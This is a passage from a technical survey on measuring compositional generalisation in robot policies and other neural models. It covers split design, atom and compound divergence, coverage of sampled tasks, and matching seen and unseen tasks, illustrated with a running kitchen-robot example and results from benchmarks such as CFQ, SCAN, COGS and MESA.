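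The difference between *c* = 2 and *c* = 1 matters because a policy might store combinations as single units. A policy that has learned "red mug" as a unit can still succeed at *c* = 2, since red mugs appear in training with other actions. At *c* = 1, that unit never occurs in training, so the policy has to handle the colour and the object separately. The held-out placements in CoMani's first suite are at the easier level, *c* = 2, because any two of their three parts occur together in training.

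To build a split at level *c*, Camposampiero and colleagues go through every group of *c* + 1 factors and move the examples that have certain reserved values for that group from training to the test set. For *c* = 1 and three factors, the groups are action with colour, action with object, and colour with object. This method needs only one training run per model, whereas the older method of testing one pair of factors at a time needs a separate run for each pair. At *c* = 1, some test examples share only one component with their nearest training example and others share two, so evaluators should record how many components are shared for each task and not just for the split.

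The number of shared components also depends on what counts as the whole task. A kitchen task described by its object, its colour and its three subgoals has five components. "Rinse the red mug, weigh it, then put it on the shelf" shares four of them with the same task for a blue mug, so the diagonal split is easy by this measure. But the training tasks never include a red mug, so the model cannot reuse a stored "red mug". A useful record therefore lists both the number of shared components and the combination that is new.

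Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image models on six datasets of pictures with known attributes, such as shape, size and colour. An answer counted as correct only if every attribute was right. No model generalised properly at *c* = 0, and almost every model was perfect when nothing was new. In between, accuracy usually rose with *c*. On two of the datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D, most models scored close to 100% above *c* = 1 but did poorly at *c* = 1. The other datasets had no such clear step, so a given value of *c* does not correspond to a particular drop in accuracy.

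Networks with a separate sub-network for each attribute did best, on average 21 points above the strongest family of ordinary models. All of these models only label pictures, so the results support the order of the ladder but don't show how much a robot's performance would drop at each step.

### Atom and compound divergence

The ladder measures the distance of each test task separately. Keysers and colleagues compare a whole training set with a whole test set, and require the two to have similar parts but different combinations. They measure this with two numbers, one for the basic parts, which they call atoms, and one for the ways of joining them, which they call compounds.

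The Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) dataset has 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies, each with a database query that retrieves the answer. A program generated the questions from 443 rules. The atoms are the individual rules, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. In a simplified example from the CFQ paper, a model could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?", which combines familiar words and question forms in a new way.

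To compare two sets of frequencies, they use the Chernoff coefficient. If atom or compound *k* has share pₖ in training and share qₖ in the test, then

*C* = Σₖ pₖ^*a* · qₖ^(1−*a*)

The coefficient *C* is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the two sets have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 − *C*. Keysers and colleagues set *a* = 0.5 for atoms and *a* = 0.1 for compounds.

The kitchen grid is small enough to do this by hand, with objects and colours as atoms, pairs as compounds, and equal numbers of demonstrations or rollouts in each cell. With the diagonal held out, each of the eight atoms makes up one eighth of the training set and one eighth of the test set. Each contributes √(1/8 × 1/8) = 1/8, so *C* = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. For the split that leaves only green jugs in training, the calculation is:

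| Atom | Share in training | Share in test | √(p × q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 3/24 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| Bowl | 4/24 | 0 | 0 |
| Plate | 4/24 | 0 | 0 |
| Jug | 1/24 | 3/8 | 0.125 |
| Red | 2/24 | 2/8 | 0.144 |
| Blue | 3/24 | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| Green | 4/24 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 3/24 | 1/8 | 0.125 |

The last column adds up to 0.644, so the atom divergence is 0.356, above the maximum of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues accept. The split therefore has a fault that the coverage check did not reveal.

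No pair occurs in both training and test in either split, so the compound divergence is 1 for both. Suppose that 1% of the training demonstrations in the diagonal split show a red mug, and that red mugs make up a quarter of the test. The coefficient becomes 0.01^0.1 × 0.25^0.9 = 0.18, and the compound divergence falls to 0.82. If red mugs made up a quarter of the training data, the coefficient would be only slightly higher, at 0.25. With *a* = 0.5, the 1% leak would raise the coefficient to only 0.05. The low value of *a* makes the measure much more sensitive to whether a compound occurs in training than to how often it occurs.

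In CFQ the compounds overlap, because small groups of rules sit inside larger ones. To avoid double counting, Keysers and colleagues give little weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one. The program that builds the split starts with two empty sets and keeps adding the question that brings both divergences closest to their targets, sometimes removing a question when it gets stuck. Its choices are partly random, so it can produce many splits with the same divergences. The splits with the highest compound divergence, at an atom divergence of about 0.02 or less, are the hardest test.

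Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network on such splits:

| Data and split | Compound divergence | Mean accuracy of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| CFQ, random | 0.00 | 97.4% to 98.5% |
| CFQ, maximum divergence | 0.69 to 0.71 | 14.9% to 18.9% |
| SCAN, random | 0.05 | 99.9% to 100% |
| SCAN, maximum divergence | 0.73 to 0.74 | 1.1% to 6.1% |

They also built splits at intervals of 0.1 between these extremes. Accuracy on CFQ fell as compound divergence rose, while on SCAN it stayed near 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, against 11% to 22% for the difference in length between training and test examples. Length may still have contributed, because the training examples in the hardest splits were shorter on average than the test examples. Splits with nearly the same divergence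 could also give very different results. The networks scored 29% to 37% on the first of the three hardest CFQ splits, about twice their average over all three. Evaluators should therefore build several splits even when they control the divergence.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found the opposite relationship. They made variants of SCAN with up to 90 extra invented verbs, which behaved like "walk" or "run", and tested networks on "jump", which appeared only by itself in training. Accuracy and compound divergence both rose with the number of extra verbs, and their correlation over 24 datasets was 0.94.

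The kitchen grid shows how this can happen. If the evaluators add four more colours to training, on all four objects, each object appears in seven colours instead of three, which should make it easier to learn objects and colours separately. But the test contains none of the new colours, so the atom divergence rises from 0 to 0.17. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence close to zero, while in the SCAN variants it rose together with compound divergence. A high divergence does not always mean a hard test, so evaluators should also record how many partners each component has in training.

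### When the training data do not settle the answer

For some held-out combinations, even a perfect learner could not work out the right behaviour from training. Suppose the kitchen robot has learned to warm mugs in the microwave and bowls on the stove, and "warm the jug" is held out. Nothing in training determines which appliance to use for a jug, so choosing the wrong one is not evidence that the robot cannot recombine what it has learned.

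Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argued in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. As Moisio and colleagues explain, the formal version uses an imaginary learner that memorises the inputs and result of every step it sees in training. The learner can chain these steps in new ways, but it cannot guess the result of a step it has not seen. The test is fair if the training data include every step it needs.

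This definition rules out some well-known tests. *COGS* (2020) tests models on translating English sentences into logical formulas. In one of its tests, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as the object of a sentence, and models have to interpret them as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." Small networks trained from scratch score close to zero. Moisio and colleagues report that Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) consider this task ill-posed. Part of their evidence is that the task becomes easy when some of the test sentences are added to the training data, and that pretrained models, which have already learned the structure, do it easily.

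Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that the task is hard. People understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never met in that position, so they think it reasonable to expect the same of a model. They also ran an experiment. Without ever showing the held-out arrangement, they gradually added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data:

| Training data (each row includes the rows above) | Accuracy on the held-out arrangement |
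|---|---|
| Original kinds of phrase, with more sentences | 1.7% |
| Phrases such as "a dog eating a bone", as subjects and objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, as in "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of phrase | 92.4% |

The researchers enlarged the first dataset to match the size of the largest, so the improvement does not come from more data. As they had predicted, the verb tenses, which add no new kind of noun phrase, made little difference. Results in the middle rows varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 18 points.

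The experiment shows that networks can generalise to an arrangement that is unfair under the strict definition. It doesn't show that the original training data were sufficient, and the low score on those data may be due more to the dataset than to the networks. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues earlier reached a similar conclusion about SCAN in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, where simple changes to the training data brought ordinary networks close to perfect scores.

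To check a held-out cell, evaluators can look for two rules that both fit all the training data but give different answers for that cell. In the split with only green jugs, "fetch the thing shaped like a jug" and "fetch the green thing shaped like a jug" both fit, but only the first covers the yellow jug. The evaluators can drop the cell or add a jug in another colour to training. If the amount of data is fixed, adding variety leaves fewer examples of everything else, which can lower accuracy. In the SCAN variants with 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76% when Moisio and colleagues also added 90 new sentence patterns.

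### When the policy is pretrained

Evaluators control the demonstrations used to fine-tune a policy, but rarely its pretraining data. A vision-language-action model's pretraining data almost certainly includes pictures and descriptions of red mugs, so for such a policy "unseen" can only mean unseen in fine-tuning.

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, measured this effect with COGS, which limits certain words to certain positions in training. "Hedgehog", for example, appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. But the data used to pretrain a language model contains plenty of sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. Kim and colleagues replaced the controlled words with letter strings absent from the pretraining data, or gave each word an internal representation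 the model had never used. T5, a pretrained model, did worse under both conditions than on the original test.

*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) compares models with and without pretraining, which helps check whether unfamiliar words simply make any task harder. Replacing the words drastically reduced performance for the pretrained models but not for the others, so the pretrained models had been benefiting from earlier exposure to the original words.

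Pretraining also helps in ways other than making the English test words familiar. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, tested models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code. These models still did significantly better on SCAN and COGS, which are in English, than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Pretrained models also generally did worse than those trained from scratch in the image experiments of Camposampiero and colleagues.

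Earlier exposure to a held-out combination usually makes it easier, so a large gap between seen and unseen combinations is still informative, because the policy failed despite any help it had. A small gap might mean that the policy recombines its components, or that it had met the combinations before. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) relies on this reasoning. The paper acknowledges that its pretrained models may have met the held-out combinations. The models still did much better on a random split, so the paper concludes that new combinations were difficult even with possible earlier exposure.

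When the gap is small, evaluators can try to estimate exposure. Peng, Uselis and colleagues did this in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* for CLIP, a family of models that match pictures with captions. On synthetic data, where they knew which pairings the models had trained on, accuracy fell steadily from fully seen to partly unseen to fully unseen pairings. They had no such record for three existing benchmarks, so they estimated exposure from overlap with COCO, a public set of captioned photographs that stood in for the training data.

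Robot evaluators can also make the components new, as Kim and colleagues did. They could 3D-print an object in an unusual shape, give it an invented name, show it in three colours during fine-tuning and hold out a fourth. The pretraining data then cannot contain the held-out pair. However, the policy learns about the object only from the evaluators' demonstrations, so the evaluators need enough demonstrations, in enough different combinations, for the object to count as a known component.

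## Drawing training and test tasks at random

The kitchen's 16 pairs of object and colour fit in one small table, so evaluators can choose the held-out cells by hand. Longer tasks have far too many combinations for that. Many studies use a task sampler instead, a program that creates tasks by drawing components at random under stated rules. A sampler for the kitchen robot could work in four steps:

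1. Draw an object and a colour from the allowed pairs.
2. Draw three different subgoals and put them in random order.
3. Discard the task and start again if it breaks a feasibility rule, such as "dry an object only after rinsing it".
4. Put the object at a random position on the counter, along with a few distractors, which are objects that the task doesn't use.

Whether a subgoal is possible often depends on what the robot has already done. In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built tasks of 6 to 18 subgoals from a library of short tasks. Each subgoal has to be possible in the scene left by the previous ones, so a task can include uncovering a block only if the block is covered at that point.

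A sampler can produce thousands of tasks with almost no effort, and it stops evaluators from picking tasks that suit their policy. Random positions also make it harder for a policy to succeed by replaying a motion tied to one layout, although it can still replay an order of subgoals. But a randomly drawn test task may still not be new, depending on how much of the space of possible tasks the training tasks cover.

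### How much the training tasks cover

Suppose that each training task has a probability *p* of containing a certain combination, and that the sampler draws the tasks independently. The probability that all *N* training tasks miss the combination is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

If all combinations of the same kind are equally likely, training covers a share of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* of them on average.

The kitchen robot has 120 possible sequences of three subgoals, so *p* = 1/120 for each. After 500 training tasks, the chance that a given sequence is still missing is (119/120)^500, or 1.5%, so about 98.5% of the sequences have appeared.

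Random sampling covers shorter pieces of a task sooner than full sequences. There are 30 ordered pairs of adjacent subgoals, such as "rinse, then dry". Each pair can take the first two places or the last two, with four choices for the remaining subgoal, so 8 of the 120 sequences contain it and *p* = 1/15. After 100 tasks, about 99.9% of the pairs have appeared.

Random draws cover whole tasks much more slowly. If the sampler draws from all 1,920 kitchen tasks, 500 draws cover about 23% of them. Covering 99% of the items of any kind takes about 4.6/*p* draws, where *p* is the chance that one draw includes a given item, so whole kitchen tasks need roughly 8,800.

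### Small, middling and huge spaces

When there are few possible combinations, a randomly drawn test repeats combinations from training. After 500 random kitchen tasks, the chance that a given pair of object and colour has not yet appeared is about one in a hundred trillion. To test on unseen pairs, evaluators therefore have to withhold them from training, as the diagonal split does.

Test sets in real benchmarks can also contain almost no new combinations. *From Sound to Sense* (Pang, 2026) examines a dataset that tests whether a model can find the object described by a spoken sentence in an aerial image. The 7,500 test sentences contain 278 different pairs of attribute and object. All but one, "brown" with "ground track field", also occur in training, so the test barely measures how well a model handles new pairs.

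In a task space of moderate size, a random test set mixes repeats of training tasks with new tasks. After 500 training draws from the 1,920 kitchen tasks, about 23% of random test tasks are repeats. A policy that succeeds on 90% of repeats and 60% of new tasks would score 67% overall. Evaluators can show the gap between repeats and new tasks by sorting the test tasks after drawing them and scoring each group separately.

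Researchers should count a task as seen even if training included it only once. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. A policy trained on four of these succeeded on 0.4% of attempts at the others. After brief further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate on them rose to 54.7%.

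Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed. Success on unseen tasks was 0.83% after training on 4 tasks, 23.93% after 8 and 82.29% after 16. Each task contains three pairs (object with container, object with button, and container with button). For a given number of training tasks, policies generally did better on unseen tasks that had more pairs seen in training.

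They then designed a set of 16 training tasks that contains each of the 48 possible pairs exactly once. Sixteen different tasks drawn at random would cover only about 69% of the pairs on average. Policies trained on the designed set reached 78.2% success on the other 48 tasks, about the same as the 78.6% that policies reached after training on all 64. When the researchers had just 16 or 32 demonstrations for further training, the designed set also gave better results on unseen tasks than random sets did.

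In a huge space, nearly every test task is new as a whole, but its parts are familiar. Suppose a larger kitchen has 20 subgoals, and each task is a sequence of six different ones. After 10,000 random training tasks, coverage looks like this:

| Piece of the sequence | Number possible | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent subgoals | 380 | 100% |
| Three adjacent subgoals | 6,840 | 99.7% |
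| Four adjacent subgoals | 116,280 | 23% |
| Five adjacent subgoals | 1,860,480 | 1.1% |
| Whole sequence | 27,907,200 | 0.04% |

A policy that stores chunks of three subgoals could complete most test tasks by joining two chunks. A small gap between training and test performance is therefore weak evidence that the policy recombines single subgoals. A large gap would be more informative, because the policy would be failing on sequences made of pairs and triples it had seen in training.

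Evaluators can make a harder test from a huge space of tasks by withholding a short series of steps from training. In the original kitchen, the training sampler could discard the 8 sequences that contain "weigh, then warm", and the test could use only those 8.

### How a sampler can skew the split

Feasibility rules change how often each component appears. Suppose the kitchen robot may dry an object only after rinsing it, which cuts the 120 sequences to 72. The share of sequences that include drying falls from one half to one sixth, while the share that include rinsing rises from one half to two thirds. Drying is now rare, and the policy's training data include it only after rinsing.

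The same rule can also produce different training sets, depending on how tasks are sampled. Rinsing comes first in 28% of tasks if the sampler draws whole sequences and discards the impossible ones, but in 20% if it draws each subgoal from those currently possible.

Discarding impossible tasks can distort the mix of task lengths much more. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) trained agents in grid worlds with coloured balls, squares, keys and doors. One sampler drew the layout, and another drew a task of one to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When the samplers worked independently, only 2.7% of the resulting problems were solvable. The others included tasks such as opening a red door in a layout without doors.

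Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report the share of problems that are solvable at each task length. Their sampler drew lengths of one to five steps equally often, but their figures imply that if evaluators discarded the unsolvable problems, about 78% of the remaining tasks would have one step and about 0.5% would have five. An average over "tasks of one to five steps" would then mostly measure performance on one-step tasks.

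Drawing the layout first, and then a task that uses only objects in it, raised the solvable share to 83.4% and removed most of this skew. But in a room with only one or two objects, where every such task was solvable, the room reveals much of the task.

Components can also be rare because the sampler draws them with unequal probabilities. Suppose 2% of kitchen tasks use a jug, and a quarter of those jugs are yellow. A sample of 500 tasks would contain 2.5 yellow jugs on average, with an 8% chance of containing none. The evaluators might list the yellow jug as seen even if none has appeared, because the sampler could have drawn it.

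The scene can reveal the task. If the sampler puts a weighing scale on the counter only when the task includes weighing, the policy can infer that subgoal from the scale and ignore the word "weigh". Similarly, if the sampler never uses a mug as a distractor, any mug on the counter must be the target.

The real-robot training scenes in *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio* (2026) each contained several copies of the target object but only one place to put it, so a policy could learn to ignore the destination in the instruction. The test scenes had several objects and several destinations. One had snacks with both a bin and a shelf, to check whether the policy would default to the shelf, where it had often put snacks in training. A policy that fails there might be unable to handle a new pairing of object and destination, or it might never have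 learned to choose between two destinations.

To keep the starting scene from revealing the task, the sampler can draw several instructions for each scene, as Luo and Wang did in CoMani. Evaluators can check whether this worked by training a small model to guess the task from the first camera image alone. If the model guesses better than chance, the image contains information about the task.

### Random and compositional splits of the same material

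Comparing a random split with a compositional one shows how much the choice of split can matter. An early example with kitchen activities is COMPACT, the 2024 dataset from *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. It comes from videos that people recorded in 45 kitchens. A model receives three short clips in a row and has to predict the description of the next action, such as "cut celery". The compositional split has 4,407 training and 2,175 test examples. It follows the divergence method of Keysers and colleagues, with verbs and nouns as the atoms. The researchers compared it with a random split of the same video collection, counting only exact matches:

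| Model | Random split | Compositional split |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained from scratch | 8.95% | 2.89% |
| ImageBind features with a trained decoder | 22.62% | 9.45% |
| IDEFICS, prompted with five examples | 17.43% | 5.76% |
| LLaMA2, prompted with five examples | 12.10% | 5.36% |

Every model lost more than half of its accuracy, including IDEFICS and LLaMA2, which the researchers had not trained on the videos and which therefore had little chance to memorise combinations from either training set. These two lost about as large a share of their accuracy as the trained models did, which suggests that the compositional test set was harder in itself. The ImageBind model also did worse at predicting the noun alone, 33.67% against 44.45%, although the nouns were about equally frequent in training and test.

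Pang's 2026 comparison has a better control. He divided the aerial-image data again and held out 17 attribute-object pairs, keeping at least two partners for every attribute and object in training. A basic speech model scored 52.3% on seen pairs and 40.1% on unseen ones. A similar model that read the sentences as text fell from 73.1% to 66.5%, although it had trained on all 17 held-out pairs and on 901 of the 1,284 test sentences. Pang concludes that recombination is hard even for text. Since the text model had already seen the combinations, the held-out sentences are probably just harder, which would account for roughly half of the speech model's 12-point drop.

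A random split can also put the same task in both the training and test sets under different names. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to apply a sequence of operations to a six-letter string and output only the final result. They trained on a random 80% of the sequences and tested on the rest. When each operation replaced letters according to an arbitrary table, the networks scored 0% on unseen sequences at every length from two to six operations.

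The researchers then padded the sequences with an operation that does nothing, and accuracy rose to almost 100%. With this padding, the same operations in the same order could appear in both the training and test sets, with the empty steps in different places.

They found a similar effect with meaningful operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, because different sequences often produce the same result. They grouped sequences of six operations that had matching results and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. Accuracy was close to zero, but it rose to about 80% as they allowed more groups to appear in both sets.

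Test accuracy depended heavily on the definition of "matching". At first, two sequences matched if they gave the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 test strings, and accuracy on the test set was 4%. With a threshold of 95%, many near-repeats of training sequences went undetected and ended up in the test set, and accuracy was 84%.

Some of the kitchen robot's tasks are also equivalent. "Warm the mug, weigh it, put it on the tray" and "weigh the mug, warm it, put it on the tray" both end with a warm mug on the tray. If the evaluators check only the final scene, a policy trained on the first sequence can pass the second by repeating the first.

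### What a paper should publish

A reader can judge a random split only if the paper describes how the researchers made it. Four things are essential:

- The sampler's rules, preferably as code with its seed. They include the probability of each component, the feasibility rules, the way the sampler chooses distractors, and the share of draws it discards at each task length.
- The size of the space, which the researchers should count after applying the feasibility rules. If the only subgoals are covering and uncovering a single block, there is just one possible sequence of any given length.
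- The number of different training tasks, separately from the number of demonstrations. In the image experiments of *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), up to four times as much data narrowed the gap only a little, while more combinations helped.
- The coverage at each order, meaning single components, pairs, triples and whole tasks.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines two useful measures for the last item. The first is the share of all valid combinations of a given order that occur in the training data. The second is the share of the combinations in the test that do not occur in training, so 0 means that training includes all of them and 1 means that it includes none. For the diagonal kitchen split with 500 random training tasks, the expected values are:

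| Order | Valid combinations in training | Test combinations missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Single components | 100% | 0 |
| Pairs of object and colour | 75% | 1 |
| Adjacent pairs of subgoals | 100% | 0 |
| Sequences of three subgoals | 98.5% | 0.015 |
| Whole tasks | 22% | 1 |

The table shows that the test covers new pairs of object and colour, and that a good score would not mean the policy can handle new sequences.

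Researchers should report each kind of pair separately, because one kind may matter more than the others. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the right choice for the first object depended on the container for the second. When the researchers reduced the number of different pairs of first object and second container from 12 to 4, while keeping the number of training tasks at 12, success on unseen tasks fell and the robot put the first object into the second object's container more often.

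Positions and movements are continuous, so evaluators can't count them in the same way. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how densely the training data cover each region. They tested world models, which predict what an action will do. Each factor by itself, such as an object's position, had to pass several checks, including one that required at least 95% of the test values to lie outside the regions where training data were sparsest. They then measured the same kind of overlap for all the factors together. A low overlap means that the test contains many new combinations of familiar values.

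Researchers should compute coverage from the files the policy trained on, not from the sampler's rules. In Pang's first attempt at the new split, a bug caused both models to train on the full original training set, including the held-out pairs. He noticed it, discarded all the results and retrained the models.

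## Making seen and unseen tasks equally hard

Even a split without leaks can mislead, because the held-out tasks may be harder or easier than the training tasks. The gap between seen and unseen success (*S* − *U*) therefore combines the effect of difficulty (*S* − *U\**) with the effect of newness (*U\** − *U*), where *U\** is the success the policy would reach on the held-out combinations if it had trained on them. If the held-out yellow jug is awkward to handle, the gap overstates the effect of newness, and if the held-out pairs are easy, the gap understates it. For example, if the kitchen robot scores 90% on seen pairs and 60% on unseen ones, but *U\** is 95%, newness lowers its success by 35 points while the gap is only 30.

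### When the unseen cases are the easy ones

In *DeepTumorVQA*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 476,000 multiple-choice questions about 9,262 CT scans of the abdomen. To test new combinations, they sorted lesions (areas of abnormal tissue) by organ and volume. Four organs (liver, kidney, pancreas and colon) and three sizes (under 2 cm³, 2 to 20 cm³ and over 20 cm³) make 12 pairs. They held out small liver lesions, large kidney lesions, medium pancreatic lesions and small colon lesions, so every organ and size still appears among the other eight. The test has 1,437 questions about seen pairs and 2,517 about unseen ones.

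Some models worked from the images alone. Others were agents that could call tools to outline an organ, measure it or look up a medical rule. In these runs, the tools were oracles that returned values from expert annotations.

| Models | Gap (seen minus unseen, in points) |
|---|---|
| Four models fine-tuned on the benchmark, images alone | +2.6 to +3.9 |
| Three models never trained on it, images alone | −2.0 to +1.5 |
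| Three agents never trained on it, with tools | −6.3 to −1.0 |
| One agent trained on examples of correct tool use | −4.4 |

With this many questions, a difference of about 3 points in either direction could be chance. The largest negative gap, 40.0% on seen pairs against 46.4% on unseen ones, is well outside that range and comes from an agent trained on neither set. Chen and colleagues explain that the held-out pairs happened to include easy cases, since a large kidney lesion is hard to miss and a medium pancreatic lesion is a convenient size to measure. They conclude that the negative gaps do not show that agents generalise better.

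That explanation fits models that look at images better than it fits these agents, whose tools returned the right volume regardless of lesion size. The two sets may also contain different mixes of questions. Guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right but only a quarter of those with four options, so a set with a higher share of yes/no questions would be easier for almost any model.

The fine-tuned models did slightly better on seen pairs, as they would if they had partly memorised them. However, Chen and colleagues report fine-tuning the models that read 2D images on all 428,000 training questions. If those include questions about the four held-out pairs, these models had already seen the pairs, and the gaps between their scores on seen and held-out pairs do not measure the effect of a pair being new.

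### Matching each unseen task with a seen one

One way to remove differences in difficulty is to test the same task in a seen and an unseen version. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for part of a large simulated robot benchmark. The benchmark has one training set for a single arm (70 tasks, 7,000 demonstrations), one for a pair of arms (57 tasks, 6,833 demonstrations), and five test suites for each robot. The table gives the scores of π0.5, which had the best average on both robots, from 50 rollouts per task.

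| Suite | What is new | One arm: tasks | One arm: success | Two arms: tasks | Two arms: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Only the distractors and the layout | 70 | 62.8% | 57 | 68.7% |
| Spatial | The target's side of the table, or which arm must act | 10 | 68.6% | 38 | 70.5% |
| Instance | The particular copy of a known kind of object | 20 | 55.4% | 18 | 48.1% |
| Composite | The combination of known subtasks | 20 | 46.7% | 15 | 37.5% |
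| Category | The kind of object | 20 | 26.4% | 17 | 18.6% |

A program chooses a separate set of distractors for each rollout so that every scene contains several object-destination pairs from training. A policy that ignores the instruction will therefore often do the wrong task, as in CoMani's matched scenes. When Wilcox and colleagues gave π0.5 random instructions from the benchmark, its success fell substantially.

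The table seems to show that π0.5 does better when objects are in unfamiliar places. But the spatial suites contain relatively few of the difficult tasks that involve boxes and cabinets. Every spatial and instance task also appears in the in-distribution suite, with the object in a familiar place or in a familiar version, so the fair comparison uses only those counterparts. Averaging the published scores for each task gives:

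| Suite | All seen tasks | Seen versions of the same tasks | Unseen versions | Gap against all tasks | Gap against the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one arm | 62.8% | 73.0% | 68.6% | −5.8 | 4.4 |
| Spatial, two arms | 68.7% | 78.4% | 70.5% | −1.8 | 7.9 |
| Instance, one arm | 62.8% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Instance, two arms | 68.7% | 71.6% | 48.1% | 20.6 | 23.5 |

Matching turns both negative gaps positive. Seen and unseen tasks can still differ in difficulty, because one half of the table may be easier to reach and one copy of an object may be easier to grip. For example, π0.5 put the rolling pin on the tray in 50% of rollouts on the familiar side and 72% on the unfamiliar side.

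### Why new compositions have no counterpart

The same matching is impossible for the composite suite, because a task there counts as unseen only if it is absent from training. Moving a tomato to the other side of the table doesn't change the instruction "put the tomato in the pan", so the same task can be in both sets. In the composite suite, training with one arm includes "put the apple on the tray" and "put the cheese on the plate", and the test is "put the apple on the plate".

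Of the composite suite's 20 tasks for one arm, 12 have a familiar structure and 8 are longer than any training task. Four of the longer tasks require putting two objects in one place, such as the fish and the garlic in the pan. The other four require opening a container, putting something in it and closing it again, whereas training tasks involved opening or closing but never both. π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of rollouts on the 12 familiar structures, slightly more than its 62.8% on seen tasks, and in 18.8% on the 8 longer ones. The longer tasks therefore account for the whole 16-point gap between its success rates on seen and composite tasks.

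Every component of a composite task should be known from training, but three of the 15 composite tasks in the two-arm suite fail this condition. They involve a carrot, broccoli or a fish, and none of the 57 training tasks does, although Wilcox and colleagues describe the suite as new arrangements of subtasks seen in training. π0.5 put the carrot in the pan 32% of the time and succeeded 82% to 94% of the time on the other four new pairs of object and destination.

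### How often the policy does the wrong task

Wilcox and colleagues also measure whether a failing policy misunderstood the instruction. For each scene, their software lists other tasks that the robot could do there, such as putting the apple on the tray when the instruction asks for the pan, and records when a failed rollout completes one of them. If *S* is the success rate and *D* the rate of completing a wrong task, the language-following rate is

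*L* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

It is the share of completed tasks that were the right ones. It is less sensitive to physical difficulty than the success rate, because a slippery object or a clumsy gripper lowers both *S* and *D*.

With two arms, π0.5's rate was 92.9% on seen tasks, 80.1% on new compositions and 28.7% on new categories. Solving the formula for *D* shows that it failed in different ways on the new compositions and new categories. On new categories it completed a wrong task in about 46% of rollouts, so it could often move objects but chose the wrong one. On new compositions it did so in only about 9%, and in another 53% it completed neither the right task nor a wrong one. Wilcox and colleagues note that these rollouts are ambiguous because the policy may have misunderstood the instruction, failed at the movement or both.

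The rate can be misleading for long tasks. In Wilcox and colleagues' example, the instruction is to open a box, put an apple in it and close it, while every wrong task on the list only involves placing one object. The wrong tasks are much easier to complete, which lowers *L* even if the policy understands the instruction perfectly. The rate also ignores partial progress, so a robot that puts one of two objects in the right place gets no credit.

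### Adding 736 more training tasks

Wilcox and colleagues tested whether more varied training would help by adding 10 demonstrations of each of 736 other tasks to the one-arm training set. This doubled the set's size, but they kept the number of training steps the same. On new compositions, π0 (an earlier version of π0.5) went from 27.5% to 28.8% and π0.5 went from 46.7% to 45.6%. Neither change was significant. The only large improvement was on the spatial suite, where π0 rose from 42.2% to 54.4% but π0.5 barely changed. Wilcox and colleagues do not treat this as a general benefit.

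More training tasks helped the robot that put objects into containers and pressed buttons, but it started with only 4 tasks, whereas MESA already trains on 70. The extra tasks also reuse the same verbs with different objects. They could make π0.5 better at new pairs, where it already had no gap between seen and unseen tasks, but they are unlikely to teach it to handle two objects in one task. Because the number of training steps stayed fixed, the policy also trained on each original demonstration about half as often.

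### An untrained model as a control

Both sets of tasks are new to a model that never trained on the benchmark, so the difference between its scores on them is an estimate of *S* − *U\**, the part of the gap that comes from difficulty.

Wilcox and colleagues ran such a model, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1-Sol, on the two-arm tasks. They gave it the instruction and the camera images, and it moved the arms by calling a tool that sets target positions for the grippers. It scored 41.2% on the in-distribution suite and 34.7% on new compositions, a drop of 6.5 points. π0.5 fell 31.2 points, from 68.7% to 37.5%. If the difference in difficulty between the suites affected both models equally, about 6.5 points of π0.5's drop would come from difficulty and about 25 from newness.

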